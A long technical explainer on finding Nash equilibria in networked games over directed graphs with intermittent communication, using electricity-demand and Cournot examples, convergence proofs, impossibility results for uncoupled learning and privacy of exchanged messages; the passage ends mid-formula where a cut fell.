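# Finding Nash equilibria in networked games with intermittent communication over directed graphs

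## What is a networked game, and what does its equilibrium look like?

A networked game is a game whose players exchange information only along the links of a communication network. Each player chooses an action to keep its own cost low, but that cost also depends on the other players' actions. The central problem, studied mainly in control theory, is to find rules that lead the players to a Nash equilibrium, a set of actions from which no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. Engineers use such games to model electricity demand, teams of mobile robots and sensor networks.

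The classical rules assume that every player continuously observes every other player. Real networks rarely allow this, since a link may run only one way and may work only part of the time. Zhai, Yuan and Su (2023), in *Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Networked Games with Intermittent Communication*, attribute these interruptions to limited bandwidth, equipment failures and the cost of transmission, among other things. Whether the players still find the equilibrium depends on how strongly their actions affect each other's costs, the shape of the network, and how much of the time it works.

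### Costs, slopes and equilibrium

Number the players 1 to N. Player i picks a number x_i, its action, and pays a cost J_i(x), where x stands for the whole list of actions (x_1, …, x_N). Some authors have the players maximise a payoff f_i instead; setting J_i = −f_i turns their version into this one. Write x_−i for everyone's actions except player i's. A list x* is a Nash equilibrium if

J_i(x_i*, x_−i*) ≤ J_i(x_i, x_−i*) for every player i and every alternative x_i.

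When the costs are smooth, calculus gives a quicker way to look for such a point. Player i controls only x_i, so at its best action the slope of J_i in the direction of x_i must be zero. Collecting these slopes, one per player, gives the pseudo-gradient:

F(x) = (∂J_1/∂x_1, …, ∂J_N/∂x_N).

F is called a pseudo-gradient because each entry is the derivative of a different function, so F need not be the gradient of any single one. Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, give the usual conditions: each J_i is twice continuously differentiable and, as a function of the player's own action, is strictly convex (bowl-shaped) and grows without bound in both directions. Under these conditions, an equilibrium x* exists and F(x*) = 0.

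Without convexity, the solutions of F(x) = 0 are only candidates for a Nash equilibrium. *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking by A Consensus Based Approach* (Ye and Hu, 2016) gives a five-player game in which player 1's payoff is −x_1³ + 3x_1x_2. At two different points, every player's payoff has zero slope in that player's own action. But at the one where x_1 = −1, player 1's payoff is at a local minimum, so player 1 would gain by moving slightly in either direction.

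Two constants describe how F behaves, and nearly every convergence theorem in the field uses both. F is strongly monotone with constant m > 0 if, for any two lists of actions x and z,

(x − z)·(F(x) − F(z)) ≥ m|x − z|²,

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up" and |x − z| is the ordinary distance between the lists. With a single player this just means that the cost curves upward at a rate of at least m. With several, it means that each player's grip on its own slope outweighs, on balance, the disturbance from everyone else. Uniqueness follows at once: if x and z were both equilibria, F would be zero at both, the left side would be zero, and so |x − z| would have to be zero too.

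The Lipschitz constant l bounds the same quantity from the other side:

|F(x) − F(z)| ≤ l|x − z|.

The constant l limits how fast the slopes can change as the actions change, and so how badly a player can misjudge its slope when its estimate of the actions is slightly off. The constant m never exceeds l, and the further apart they are, the harder the game is to solve over a poor network.

If a game has quadratic costs, then F(x) = Ax − b. The matrix A is the Jacobian of F, and its entry A_ij is the amount by which player i's slope rises when player j's action rises by one unit. If A is symmetric, m is its smallest eigenvalue and l is its largest. Both games below have quadratic costs.

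### Five buildings on one electricity price

The first example goes back to Ye and Hu (2015), in *Game Design and Analysis for Price based Demand Response*, who modelled commercial buildings with heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems. Building i needs q_i kilowatt-hours to hold its indoor temperature. Using less saves money but costs comfort, and the price per unit rises with the total that all buildings draw. Zhai and colleagues use the game with five buildings, q = (10, 15, 20, 25, 30), and the cost

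J_i(x) = (x_i − q_i)² + x_i(0.1·S + 5), where S = x_1 + … + x_5.

Building i's slope has a contribution from the price itself and a further 0.1·x_i, because its own consumption pushes the price up for every unit it buys:

F_i(x) = 2(x_i − q_i) + 0.1·S + 5 + 0.1·x_i = 2.1·x_i + 0.1·S + 5 − 2q_i.

Set all five slopes to zero and add them. The q_i sum to 100, so 2.6·S = 200 − 25 = 175 and S ≈ 67.31. Putting S back into each equation gives

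x* ≈ (3.94, 8.70, 13.46, 18.22, 22.99).

The price settles at about 11.73, and every building uses between six and seven units less than it would need for full comfort. This is an equilibrium because no building can lower its cost by changing only its own use. For example, if the other four buildings keep their use fixed, building 1's cost is 1.1·x_1² − 8.66·x_1 + 100, which is lowest, at about 82.9, when x_1 = 3.94. Using 5 units would raise the cost to about 84.2, and using 3 would raise it to about 83.9.

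Ye and Hu call these buildings price-anticipating users. Buildings that ignored their own influence on the price would drop the 0.1·x_i term and settle at (4, 9, 14, 19, 24), a slightly higher total of 70. In the 2016 paper, Ye and Hu set the fixed part of the price to 10 instead of 5, which lowers the equilibrium by 5/2.6 ≈ 1.92 for every building, to (2.01, 6.78, 11.54, 16.30, 21.06).

The Jacobian has 2.2 on the diagonal and 0.1 everywhere else. If all five actions rise by one unit, each slope rises by 2.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 2.6. If some actions rise and others fall so that the total stays the same, the price does not change, and each slope changes by 2.1 per unit change in that player's own action. These are the two eigenvalues, so m = 2.1 and l = 2.6.

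The condition F(x*) = 0 holds only when the equilibrium lies inside the range of actions the players may use. In the 2015 paper, Ye and Hu take larger buildings and a flatter price, and find an unconstrained equilibrium of (41.5, 46.4, 51.3, 56.2, 61.1) kilowatt-hours. If building 1 may not go below 45, the equilibrium becomes (45, 46.4, 51.3, 56.2, 61.1). The slope of building 1's cost is positive there, so it would pay less if it could use less. Games with such limits need a projection step, which stops each action at the edge of its range. Neither worked example limits the actions.

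### Six firms in one market

Feng and Hu (2020), in *Attack-Resilient Distributed Algorithms for Exponential Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, use a Cournot game, the textbook model of firms that sell the same product and compete by choosing quantities. Six firms face a market price of 720 − S, where S is now their total output. Firm i's cost per unit is c_i, with c = (10, 14, 18, 22, 26, 30). Its net cost is

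J_i(x) = c_i·x_i − x_i(720 − S),

which is its profit with the sign reversed. The slope is F_i(x) = c_i − 720 + S + x_i. Setting all six to zero and adding gives 7·S = 6 × 720 − 120 = 4,200, so S = 600, the price is 120, and each firm produces 120 − c_i:

x* = (110, 106, 102, 98, 94, 90).

Each firm's profit per unit equals its output, so firm 1 earns 110² = 12,100 and the six together earn 60,280.

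The six firms could earn far more than that joint figure as a group. If they pooled their profits, only the lowest-cost firm would produce, making 355 units at a price of 365 and earning 126,025. Games differ in this way from distributed optimisation, where agents cooperate to minimise the sum of their costs. As Gadjov and Pavel point out, an agent in distributed optimisation works on its objective over the full list of variables, whereas a player in a game controls only its own entry, so proofs from distributed optimisation do not simply carry over to games.

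Here the Jacobian has 2 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 7, for changes that raise all outputs equally, and 1, for changes that leave total output the same.

| | Electricity game | Cournot game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 5 | 6 |
| Effect of a player's own action on its slope | 2.2 | 2 |
| Effect of each other player's action | 0.1 | 1 |
| m | 2.1 | 1 |
| l | 2.6 | 7 |
| l/m | 1.24 | 7 |

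The electricity game is weakly coupled. If the other four buildings each use one more unit, the fifth's best reply is to use about 0.18 units less (0.4/2.2). In the Cournot game, if the five rivals each make one more unit, a firm's best reply is to make 2.5 fewer. If all six firms start one unit above equilibrium and switch to their best replies at the same time, they land 2.5 units below it, then 6.25 above, and the swings keep growing. Not knowing what the others are doing therefore affects a firm's choice much more than a building's.

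A common test for weak coupling is strict diagonal dominance, which requires the diagonal entry in every row of the Jacobian to exceed the sum of the absolute values of the others. The electricity game passes (2.2 against 0.4) and the Cournot game fails (2 against 5). Ye and Hu use the test to guarantee that a quadratic game has one equilibrium and that their method reaches it, but they call the local version of the test conservative. The Cournot game supports this, since it has a unique equilibrium despite failing the test. Zhai and colleagues define l differently, bounding each player's slope separately instead of the whole list F, which gives smaller values of about 2.21 in the electricity game and 3 in the Cournot game.

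### Gradient play when everyone sees everything

Solving the equations by hand required all the costs in one place. The players themselves can do without that. In gradient play, each player moves its action down the slope of its own cost, at a speed equal to the steepness of the slope:

dx_i/dt = −∂J_i/∂x_i(x), or for all players at once, dx/dt = −F(x).

Player i needs its own cost function and the current actions of the others, but not their cost functions. If F is strongly monotone, the actions converge to the equilibrium from any starting point. The proof, which Gadjov and Pavel give in essentially this form, measures the total error with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and falls as time passes. Take V = |x − x*|². Then

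dV/dt = 2(x − x*)·dx/dt = −2(x − x*)·F(x).

Since F(x*) = 0, subtracting it changes nothing, and strong monotonicity applies:

dV/dt = −2(x − x*)·(F(x) − F(x*)) ≤ −2m|x − x*|² = −2mV.

A quantity that always shrinks at a rate of at least 2m times its own size obeys V(t) ≤ V(0)·e^(−2mt), so the distance to the equilibrium satisfies

|x(t) − x*| ≤ e^(−mt)·|x(0) − x*|.

Convergence is exponential, with the distance to the equilibrium at least halving every 0.33 units of time in the electricity game and every 0.69 in the Cournot game. Zhai and colleagues start their simulations of the electricity game from (21, 5, 1, 13, 16), about 23.2 away from the equilibrium. With full observation, gradient play would bring the buildings within 0.01 of the equilibrium by time 3.7.

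The Lipschitz constant doesn't affect that bound because the players adjust continuously, but it matters once they move in steps. If the six firms update with a step of 0.3, each update multiplies an error common to all of them by 1 − 0.3 × 7 = −1.1, so the error grows. In the electricity game, the same step shrinks the common error, multiplying it by 1 − 0.3 × 2.6 = 0.22.

Monotonicity, by contrast, is hard to do without. Take two players with J_1 = x_1x_2 and J_2 = −x_1x_2. The pseudo-gradient is (x_2, −x_1), the product (x − z)·(F(x) − F(z)) is zero for every x and z, and gradient play circles the equilibrium (0, 0) forever. (Each player's cost is linear in its own action, so this game also lacks the strict convexity above.) Li and Pavel (2024), in *Passivity-based Gradient-Play Dynamics for Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, treat strict monotonicity, where the product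 is positive whenever x ≠ z, as critical for plain gradient play to converge exactly. They recover convergence in merely monotone games only by adding extra dynamics.

Both worked games are also potential games, which games in general are not. In a potential game, there is one function whose slope in the direction of x_i equals the slope of player i's own cost in that direction, for every i. Ye and Hu note in the 2015 paper that the electricity game has this property, and the Cournot game's symmetric Jacobian implies that it does too. Gradient play in such a game is ordinary gradient descent on that function. The function is not the players' total cost, however, and the players don't need to know that it exists.

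### Who hears whom

Gradient play as written requires each player to know every action at every moment. A directed graph describes whom each player actually receives messages from. It has one node per player and an arrow from j to i if player i receives messages from player j. Each arrow carries a positive weight a_ij, which is how much importance i gives to those messages, and a_ij = 0 if there is no arrow. The graph describes only communication, and in both example games every player affects every other through the total, whether or not an arrow connects them.

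A directed graph is strongly connected if a path along the arrows leads from every node to every other. The sparsest example on five nodes is a one-way ring, 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 1, with all weights equal to one. Information about building 2's consumption reaches building 1 only after passing through 3, 4 and 5. Without the arrow from 5 to 1, the graph is no longer strongly connected, and building 1 receives no information from the others, even indirectly.

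The Laplacian L puts the graph into a matrix. Its diagonal entry L_ii is the in-degree of node i, the sum of the weights on its incoming arrows, and its other entries are L_ij = −a_ij. For the ring:

```
 1   0   0   0  −1
−1   1   0   0   0
 0  −1   1   0   0
 0   0  −1   1   0
 0   0   0  −1   1
```

If each node holds a number z_i, then Lz lists each node's disagreement with the nodes it receives information from. For example, if the nodes have values (10, 15, 20, 25, 30), then Lz = (−20, 5, 5, 5, 5), because node 1 is 20 below node 5 and every other node is 5 above the one before it. When each node reduces its disagreement by following dz/dt = −Lz, node 1 rises and the others fall. These changes cancel, so the average stays at 20 and all five nodes converge to it. The dynamics preserve the average on weight-balanced graphs, in which each node's total incoming weight equals its total outgoing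 weight, but many strongly connected graphs are not balanced.

Every row of L sums to zero, so L sends any list of equal numbers to zero. If the graph is strongly connected, L has rank N − 1 and sends nothing else to zero, as *On graph theoretic results underlying the analysis of consensus in multi-agent systems* (2009) explains. All its other eigenvalues have positive real parts, so disagreement dies out. *Average Consensus on General Strongly Connected Digraphs* (2012) gives the eigenvalues for a one-way ring of n nodes. With unit weights they are 1 − ω^k for k = 0, …, n − 1, where ω = e^(2πi/n) and i here is the imaginary unit. With five nodes the smallest nonzero real part is 1 − cos 72° ≈ 0.69, so disagreement fades roughly like e^(−0.69t). That real part is 0.5 with six nodes and only about 0.05 with twenty.

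### What breaks when players cannot see

On the one-way ring, building 1 receives information only from building 5. It knows its own cost function but cannot evaluate the slope, because the slope depends on S. In *Nash Equilibrium Seeking Over Directed Graphs*, Tang, Yi and colleagues (2020) call the classical rule "unimplementable" in this setting, which is known as partial-decision information.

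Suppose the players use the rule anyway, counting only the neighbour they hear and treating everyone else as zero. In both examples below, their actions still converge smoothly, but not to the equilibrium. Each building stops where 2.2·x_i + 0.1·x_(i−1) = 2q_i − 5, with x_0 standing for x_5. The five settle at about (5.72, 11.10, 15.40, 19.75, 24.10), a total of 76.1 instead of 67.3. A utility might tolerate that 13 per cent excess. Six firms on a one-way ring settle where 2·x_i + x_(i−1) = 720 − c_i. Adding the six equations gives 3·S = 4,200, so the total S is 1,400, against 600 at the equilibrium, and the price formula gives −680.

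The proof for full observation fails at one identifiable line. Player i now follows the slope at the actions it believes in, so dx/dt equals −F(x) plus an error, and the derivative of V picks up an extra term:

dV/dt ≤ −2m|x − x*|² + 2|x − x*|·|error in the slopes|.

The first part still pulls the actions towards the equilibrium, but the second can push them away. The Lipschitz property bounds the second part only by a constant times the gap between believed and actual actions. While that gap persists, the bound allows the players to settle up to |error|/m from the equilibrium. This distance goes to zero if the gap does.

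There are objections to simply publishing the total, even in the two example games, where that seems to be enough. Tang and colleagues consider a broadcast from a central coordinator little different from full observation, and in the 2015 paper Ye and Hu doubt that an electricity provider could supply the running total to every user while all of them keep adjusting. In games whose costs depend on individual actions and not just on their sum, one published number would not be enough. The usual remedy is for each player to keep a running estimate of the actions it cannot see and correct it by exchanging information with its neighbours.

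*Safe Distributed Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) studies "generalized" games, in which the actions open to one player depend on what the others do. Each player has access only to its neighbours' decisions and evaluates its slope at its own estimates. The paper warns that, until the algorithm has converged, estimation errors may drive the players' decisions outside the set that the constraints allow.

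## How does this differ from methods that assume the other players' objectives are known?

Solving the electricity game by hand required all five cost functions at once, but gradient play does not. Methods for finding a Nash equilibrium differ mainly in how much they assume the players know about one another, and most methods in the literature fall into one of four levels of assumed knowledge.

### Four levels of knowledge

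When all objectives are known, one machine can collect every cost function and solve the game outright. The problem it solves is a variational inequality: find a list x* of allowed actions such that

F(x*)·(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every allowed list x.

If x* lies inside the limits on the actions, this reduces to F(x*) = 0. The players do not need the machine if each knows every cost function, because each can then solve the whole game alone and play its own part of the answer. If the game has several equilibria, they also have to pick the same one. Even with complete knowledge, the computation is not always easy. Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, shows that linear programming quickly solves two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and presents evidence that no comparably fast method exists for two-player games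 in general.

Under full observation, each player knows its own cost function and sees everyone's current actions. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call an adjustment rule "uncoupled" if it uses only this information and therefore doesn't depend on other players' cost functions. Gradient play and always switching to the best reply are both uncoupled.

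The algorithms for one-way and intermittent links work under partial-decision information, where messages from neighbours take the place of seeing everyone's actions.

The most restricted player knows only its own past actions and the payoffs that followed. Talebi (2013), in *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays*, calls learning rules that use only this information "completely uncoupled" and compares the game to a black box, since the player need not know how many others take part. A building could vary its consumption slightly and compare the resulting costs. But if other buildings change their consumption at the same time, the cost difference reflects their changes as well as its own.

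| Level | What a player knows | Who computes what | What travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objectives known | Every cost function | One machine, or each player alone, finds the whole equilibrium | Cost functions and the answer, once |
| Full observation | Its own cost function and all current actions | Each player updates its own action | Every action, to everyone, in every round |
| Partial-decision information | Its own cost function and its neighbours' messages | Each player updates its action and its estimates | Estimates, to neighbours only |
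| Payoff only | Its own past actions and payoffs | Each player updates its own action | Nothing |

### The electricity game with and without a central machine

A computer programmed with the form of the costs needs only the five values q_i to repeat the hand calculation. The buildings send it these values, and it returns their equilibrium actions.

Now put the buildings on the one-way ring, each knowing only its own q_i. Gade, Winnicki and Bose (2019), in *On Privatizing Equilibrium Computation in Aggregate Games over Networks*, describe a suitable rule, which they credit to Koshal and colleagues. It applies to aggregative games, in which the others affect a player only through a total or an average. Each building keeps an estimate of average consumption, which at the start is simply its own consumption. In every round it does three things:

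1. It averages its estimate with the one it hears.
2. It moves its action down the slope of its cost, taking the total to be five times that average.
3. It adds the change in its own action to its estimate.

The last step keeps the mean of the five estimates equal to true average consumption, so once the estimates are equal, they are also correct. Gade and colleagues state the rule for two-way links and a shrinking step size. The rule also converges in this game on the ring, with equal weights and a constant step size of 0.2.

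Suppose the buildings start again at (21, 5, 1, 13, 16). Building 1 receives 16 from building 5 and averages it with its own 21 to get 18.5. It therefore estimates total consumption at 92.5, when the actual total is 56. Its slope is 2.1 × 21 + 0.1 × 92.5 + 5 − 20 = 38.35 instead of 34.7, so it cuts its consumption by 7.67, to 13.33. Its estimate of the average falls by the same amount, to 10.83. Despite this poor initial estimate, the five actions are within 0.18 of the equilibrium after ten rounds and within 0.01 after twenty.

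Full observation with the same step takes fifteen rounds, five fewer than when the buildings can't see each other's actions. But the ring carries only five numbers a round, 100 in all, whereas under full observation each building sends its action to four others every round, which makes 300. The central machine needs far fewer messages than either, but every building has to give it its q_i.

### What ignorance of the other costs rules out

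Both distributed methods rely on the game having convenient properties. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule converges to the equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium. Their theorem covers smooth rules in which the rate at which a player changes its action depends on the current actions and its own payoff function. It requires the equilibrium to be stable, with small deviations dying out exponentially. It assumes nothing else about the rules, which can include ones where players ignore their own interests.

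One of their two proofs uses a three-player game due to James Jordan. Each player chooses between two actions at random, and x_i is the probability that player i takes its first action. Player i wants to differ from the next player round the cycle, with player 3 looking to player 1. It receives a_i for playing its first action against the other's second, 1 for the reverse, and nothing if the two match. Its expected payoff is

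a_i·x_i·(1 − x_(i+1)) + (1 − x_i)·x_(i+1).

Three players with two actions each cannot all choose a different action from the next player in the cycle, so the only equilibrium involves randomising. Player i randomises only if both actions give it the same expected payoff, which requires x_(i+1) = a_i/(1 + a_i). Player 1's equilibrium strategy therefore depends on a_3, which appears only in player 3's payoff. If all three a's equal 1, every x_i is ½.

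If a_3 is raised to 1.1, the equilibrium moves to (0.524, 0.5, 0.5). Player 1's payoff function has not changed, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 the same way in both games. In the new game, player 1 must stay still at this point because it is the equilibrium. Player 1 must therefore also stay still there in the original game, where the point is not an equilibrium. The same argument with other values of a_3 near 1 shows that, as long as the other two play ½, player 1 stays at any action near ½. This also holds for players 2 and 3.

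The matrix that describes small deviations from the original equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. Stability would require all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, attribute the failure to a player's inability to distinguish its game from nearby ones in which its equilibrium strategy would be different. Restricting the rule to games very close to Jordan's doesn't help, because the proof works in an arbitrarily small neighbourhood.

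### Rules with memory

The proof assumes that the rule keeps track only of the current actions. A player that also uses memory can do better. In Jordan's game with every a_i = 1, gradient play gives deviations w_i from ½ that obey dw_i/dt = −2w_(i+1), which spiral outwards, growing like e^t. If each player instead responds to the slope it expects half a unit of time ahead, this amounts to replacing w_(i+1) by w_(i+1) + 0.5·dw_(i+1)/dt, and the deviations shrink like e^(−t) when the forecasts are accurate. A player can make the forecast from the recent trend in its own payoffs, so the rule is still uncoupled.

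Toonsi and Shamma (2026) develop this idea in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*. They call a rule "higher-order" if players keep extra variables besides their actions. They show that for almost any finite game with an equilibrium in which every player gives every action a positive probability, some higher-order uncoupled rule converges to that equilibrium from nearby starting points. They extend the result to players who observe only their realised payoffs.

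However, Toonsi and Shamma also show that no single rule works for every game, by constructing pairs of games where any rule that is stable at one game's equilibrium is unstable at the other's. Their existence result lets the extra variables depend on the game, so whoever designs them needs to know something about all the players' payoffs. Some equilibria also require extra variables that are themselves unstable. In an earlier paper, *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023), Toonsi and Shamma found this for the mixed equilibrium of a two-player coordination game, and judged such rules unsuitable as a model of learning.

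Random search is another way round the theorem. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods of play will almost surely reach a pure-strategy equilibrium, if the game has one. However, the search can be slow in a large game.

### How many messages an equilibrium can take

Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, prove a lower bound on that time. In their setting each player knows its own payoff function, has unlimited computing power, and may send anything to anyone. They count only the bits exchanged. For games with n players and two actions each, they prove that, for some constant ε > 0, finding an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by switching, takes at least 2^(εn) bits in the worst case. The bound also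 applies to randomized protocols, and it still holds if a fraction ε of the players are exempt from the equilibrium condition. For uncoupled rules, it implies that the number of rounds grows exponentially with n.

Memory and forecasts cannot overcome this limit, and neither can a central machine, because the players would first have to send it their payoff functions. In such a game each player's payoff table has 2^n entries, and the theorem implies that, in general, any summary sufficient to find an equilibrium must also grow exponentially with n.

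The proof starts from a graph with exponentially many nodes and a hidden path whose end takes exponentially many look-ups to find. Babichenko and Rubinstein split the description of the path between two parties, so that each look-up requires an exchange of messages. They then turn the path into a continuous function whose approximate fixed points (points the function barely moves) occur only at path ends. Finally, they build a game in which one party does best by copying the other's point, and the other does best by playing the function's value at the first party's point. At an approximate equilibrium the two agree, so their common point is nearly fixed and reveals the end of the path. Checking a proposed equilibrium, by contrast, takes very little communication.

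### Why strongly monotone games escape both results

Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in some special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. They explain that belonging to such a family is itself information about the other players' payoffs. Assuming strong monotonicity also gives information about the other players, because it is a condition on all the cost functions together. No player can verify it from its own cost alone.

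In Jordan's game, a player's expected payoff is linear in its own action, so at equilibrium every action gives it the same expected payoff. This is why changing a_3 could change player 1's equilibrium action while the other players' actions stayed the same. In a strongly monotone game, each player's cost is strictly convex in its own action, so it has exactly one best reply to any given actions of the others. A change in another player's cost can then affect a player's equilibrium action only by changing the others' actions. If building 2 needs 16 units instead of 15, its equilibrium use rises by 0.92 and the total by 0.77, and building 1 cuts its own use by 0.04. Building 1 responds correctly to the total without learning q_2.

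Hart and Mas-Colell's other example shows that convexity in one's own action is not enough to guarantee that some uncoupled rule converges. Two players each pick a point in a disc, and near the equilibrium at the centre player i's cost is |x_i − 2x_j|², so each wants to be twice as far out as the other. Both have a unique best reply, yet no uncoupled rule converges throughout the surrounding family of games. In each coordinate, the Jacobian of F has 2 on the diagonal and −4 off it, with eigenvalues 6 and −2. The negative eigenvalue violates strong monotonicity, so that assumption excludes this kind of mutual escalation.

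The communication bound fails to apply for a related reason. A hidden path needs places where the local slopes give no clue to the equilibrium's position, and a strongly monotone game has none, since (x − x*)·F(x) ≥ m|x − x*|² at every point. If the players take gradient steps of size α under full observation, expanding the square gives

|x − αF(x) − x*|² ≤ (1 − 2αm + α²l²)·|x − x*|².

With α = m/l², each step multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − m²/l², so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with (l/m)². If N buildings shared the electricity price, m would stay at 2.1 and l would be 2.1 + 0.1N. The bound guarantees that the distance shrinks 2,300-fold within 15 rounds for five buildings and about 500 for a hundred, which is much slower than exponential growth. When players cannot see all the actions, convergence requires further conditions because their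 estimates must also converge.

### What stays private

None of these distributed algorithms sends a cost function, but the messages can reveal one. Suppose an eavesdropper on the ring knows the update rule, the step size and the form of the costs, and listens to the links into and out of building 1. It hears 16 from building 5 and 21 from building 1, then 10.83 from building 1 a round later. The first two average 18.5, so building 1 must have changed its consumption by 10.83 − 18.5 = −7.67, and dividing by −0.2 gives the slope of its cost, 38.35. Building 1's first message was its actual consumption, which leaves one unknown in 2.1 × 21 + 0.1 × 92.5 + 5 − 2q_1 = 38.35. The eavesdropper can therefore work out that q_1 = 10, which is the number the building would have given to the central machine.

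Gade and colleagues describe this attack in a Cournot game with five firms, where a single compromised firm that also observes total output recovers every rival's production cost function up to a constant. They propose that each player send a differently perturbed estimate to each neighbour, with perturbations that add up to zero. The players still reach the exact equilibrium, and an adversary cannot tell which cost belongs to whom, provided that the network among the honest players is connected and not bipartite (divisible into two groups with links only between them). The method is for two-way networks. It would have no effect on a one-way ring, where each player sends to only one neighbour and its single perturbation would have to be zero.

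*Privacy and Robustness Guarantees in Distributed Dynamics for Aggregative Games* (2019) shows that, for a restricted class of cost functions, the other players cannot uniquely reconstruct a player's private values even if they all collude. This guarantee is weak because the colluders may still narrow the values down.

Differential privacy is a stricter standard. If two games differ only in one player's cost function, the probability of any set of observed messages must differ between them by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε now measures the privacy lost. The usual method is to add random noise to every message. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially private Nash equilibrium seeking for networked aggregative games*, found a trade-off between privacy and the accuracy of the final actions. Chen, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Communication-efficient and Differentially-private Distributed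 Nash Equilibrium Seeking with Linear Convergence*, obtained linear convergence on directed graphs, but only to a neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

Chen and Ma (2025), in *Differentially Private Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Time-Varying Digraphs*, aim to avoid that loss of accuracy on one-way networks whose links change over time, as long as the links combined over each time window of bounded length connect everyone. Players add noise to their estimates of the average and multiply what they receive by a "weakening factor" that shrinks to zero. They state that the players converge to the exact equilibrium with probability one and that the total privacy loss stays finite over infinitely many rounds. Stronger privacy slows convergence because it needs noise that grows faster, which in turn needs a weakening factor that shrinks faster. In their simulations, the error first fell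 below 0.5 after 64 rounds with six players and 89 with seventeen.

The convergence half of this guarantee is doubtful. The theorem assumes that the step sizes have a finite sum, but the last step of its proof requires the sum to be infinite. The weakening factor also multiplies the whole shared estimate, signal as well as noise, so as the actions settle, the estimate fades to zero instead of approaching the true average. This error would be hard to see in the simulation because the generators barely affect one another. Taking the average to be zero moves their equilibrium by only about 0.08. In the electricity game, buildings that took the total to be zero would settle at 83.3 units instead of 67.3. The proof of the privacy bound relies on the same convergence.

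Chen and Ma's definition of privacy is also narrow, because it only compares cost functions that have the same slopes near the equilibrium. Changing q_1 from 10 to 11 alters building 1's slope everywhere, so the definition doesn't cover the number that the eavesdropper found.

When players communicate only some of the time, the timing of a message can carry information. Meng and Ma (2026), in *Dual Privacy Guarantees for Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Aggregative Games*, randomise both when players transmit and how the values they send are rounded. They prove convergence and guarantee that, at each round, the probability of any observation differs by at most a small δ between the two games compared. With coarse enough rounding and a small enough trigger threshold, the guarantee holds over infinitely many rounds.

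## How can a player respond to actions it cannot see?

The five buildings on the one-way ring needed to estimate only one number, but in most games a player needs a separate estimate of each action it cannot see. Let y_ij be player i's estimate of player j's action, and let y_i = (y_i1, …, y_iN) be player i's whole list. In nearly every algorithm for partial-decision information, each player simultaneously averages its list with its neighbours' lists and moves its action down the slope of its own cost, evaluated at its own list.

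In this section every link works all the time and in both directions, with a_ij = a_ji. One-way links and silent periods need further arguments, given later. The Laplacian of a two-way network is symmetric, and if the network is connected its eigenvalues are 0 < λ₂ ≤ … ≤ λ_N. The number λ₂, the algebraic connectivity, is the rate at which disagreement fades when the nodes only average. With unit weights, λ₂ is 1.38 for a two-way ring of five nodes, 1 for a ring of six and about 0.10 for a ring of twenty. If every pair of N nodes has a link, λ₂ = N, and no other network of N nodes with unit weights has a larger λ₂.

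### Estimates that follow the true actions

Ye and Hu start from leader-following consensus, in which a group of agents tracks a signal that only some of them receive. Each player acts as the leader for its own action, and everyone else follows:

```
dx_i/dt  = −ε · ∂J_i/∂x_i(y_i)
dy_ij/dt = −Σ_k a_ik (y_ij − y_kj) − a_ij (y_ij − x_j)
```

The first line is gradient play evaluated at the estimated actions and slowed by a factor ε. In the second line, player i moves its estimate of player j's action towards its neighbours' estimates. If j is a neighbour, player i also moves the estimate towards j's true action.

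Suppose the five buildings are on a two-way ring, so that building 1's neighbours are buildings 2 and 5. They start again at (21, 5, 1, 13, 16), and each assumes at first that every building uses as much as it does. Building 1 therefore estimates the total as 105 when it is 56, and computes a slope of 39.6 instead of 34.7. Its estimate of building 2's use starts at 21 and is pulled towards building 2's own estimate (5), building 5's estimate (16) and building 2's true use (5), so it falls at a rate of 16 + 5 + 16 = 37. Its estimate of building 3's use falls at a rate of only 21, because building 1 has no link to building 3 and receives only its neighbours' estimates.

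Oddly, each player also estimates its own action and evaluates its slope at that estimate, y_ii. Since a_ii = 0, information about x_i reaches y_ii only through the player's neighbours.

If the actions were fixed, the estimates would converge to them, with errors on this ring decaying roughly like e^(−0.32t). But gradient play in the electricity game shrinks the action error at a rate of at least 2.1, so at equal speeds the buildings' actions would change much faster than the estimates could follow. A small factor ε slows the actions, so that the estimates settle at y_ij = x_j before the actions have changed much. The actions then follow ordinary gradient play, but more slowly. Ye and Hu prove that, if F is strongly monotone and the slopes are globally Lipschitz, every ε below some threshold gives exponential convergence from any starting point. Without the global Lipschitz property, the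 threshold depends on how far from the equilibrium the players start. A separate result for quadratic potential games covers the Cournot game, even though that game fails the diagonal dominance test.

The proof gives a formula for the threshold, but it depends on constants that are hard to evaluate. For the two worked games on two-way rings with unit weights, the eigenvalues of the combined system give the exact threshold. The electricity game converges for every ε up to about 2.8. The six-firm game converges only for ε below about 0.90. At ε = 1 it diverges, and the firms' outputs swing further and further from equilibrium, with neighbouring firms on opposite sides of it. Ye and Hu simulated the electricity game with the fixed part of the price at 10 and every action and estimate starting at −10, and the buildings still reached the equilibrium.

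### One list for action and estimates

The augmented gradient play of Gadjov and Pavel has no separate estimate of a player's own action. Player i's list contains its actual action, y_ii = x_i, and the players average the whole list:

```
dx_i/dt  = −∂J_i/∂x_i(y_i) − Σ_k a_ik (x_i − y_ki)
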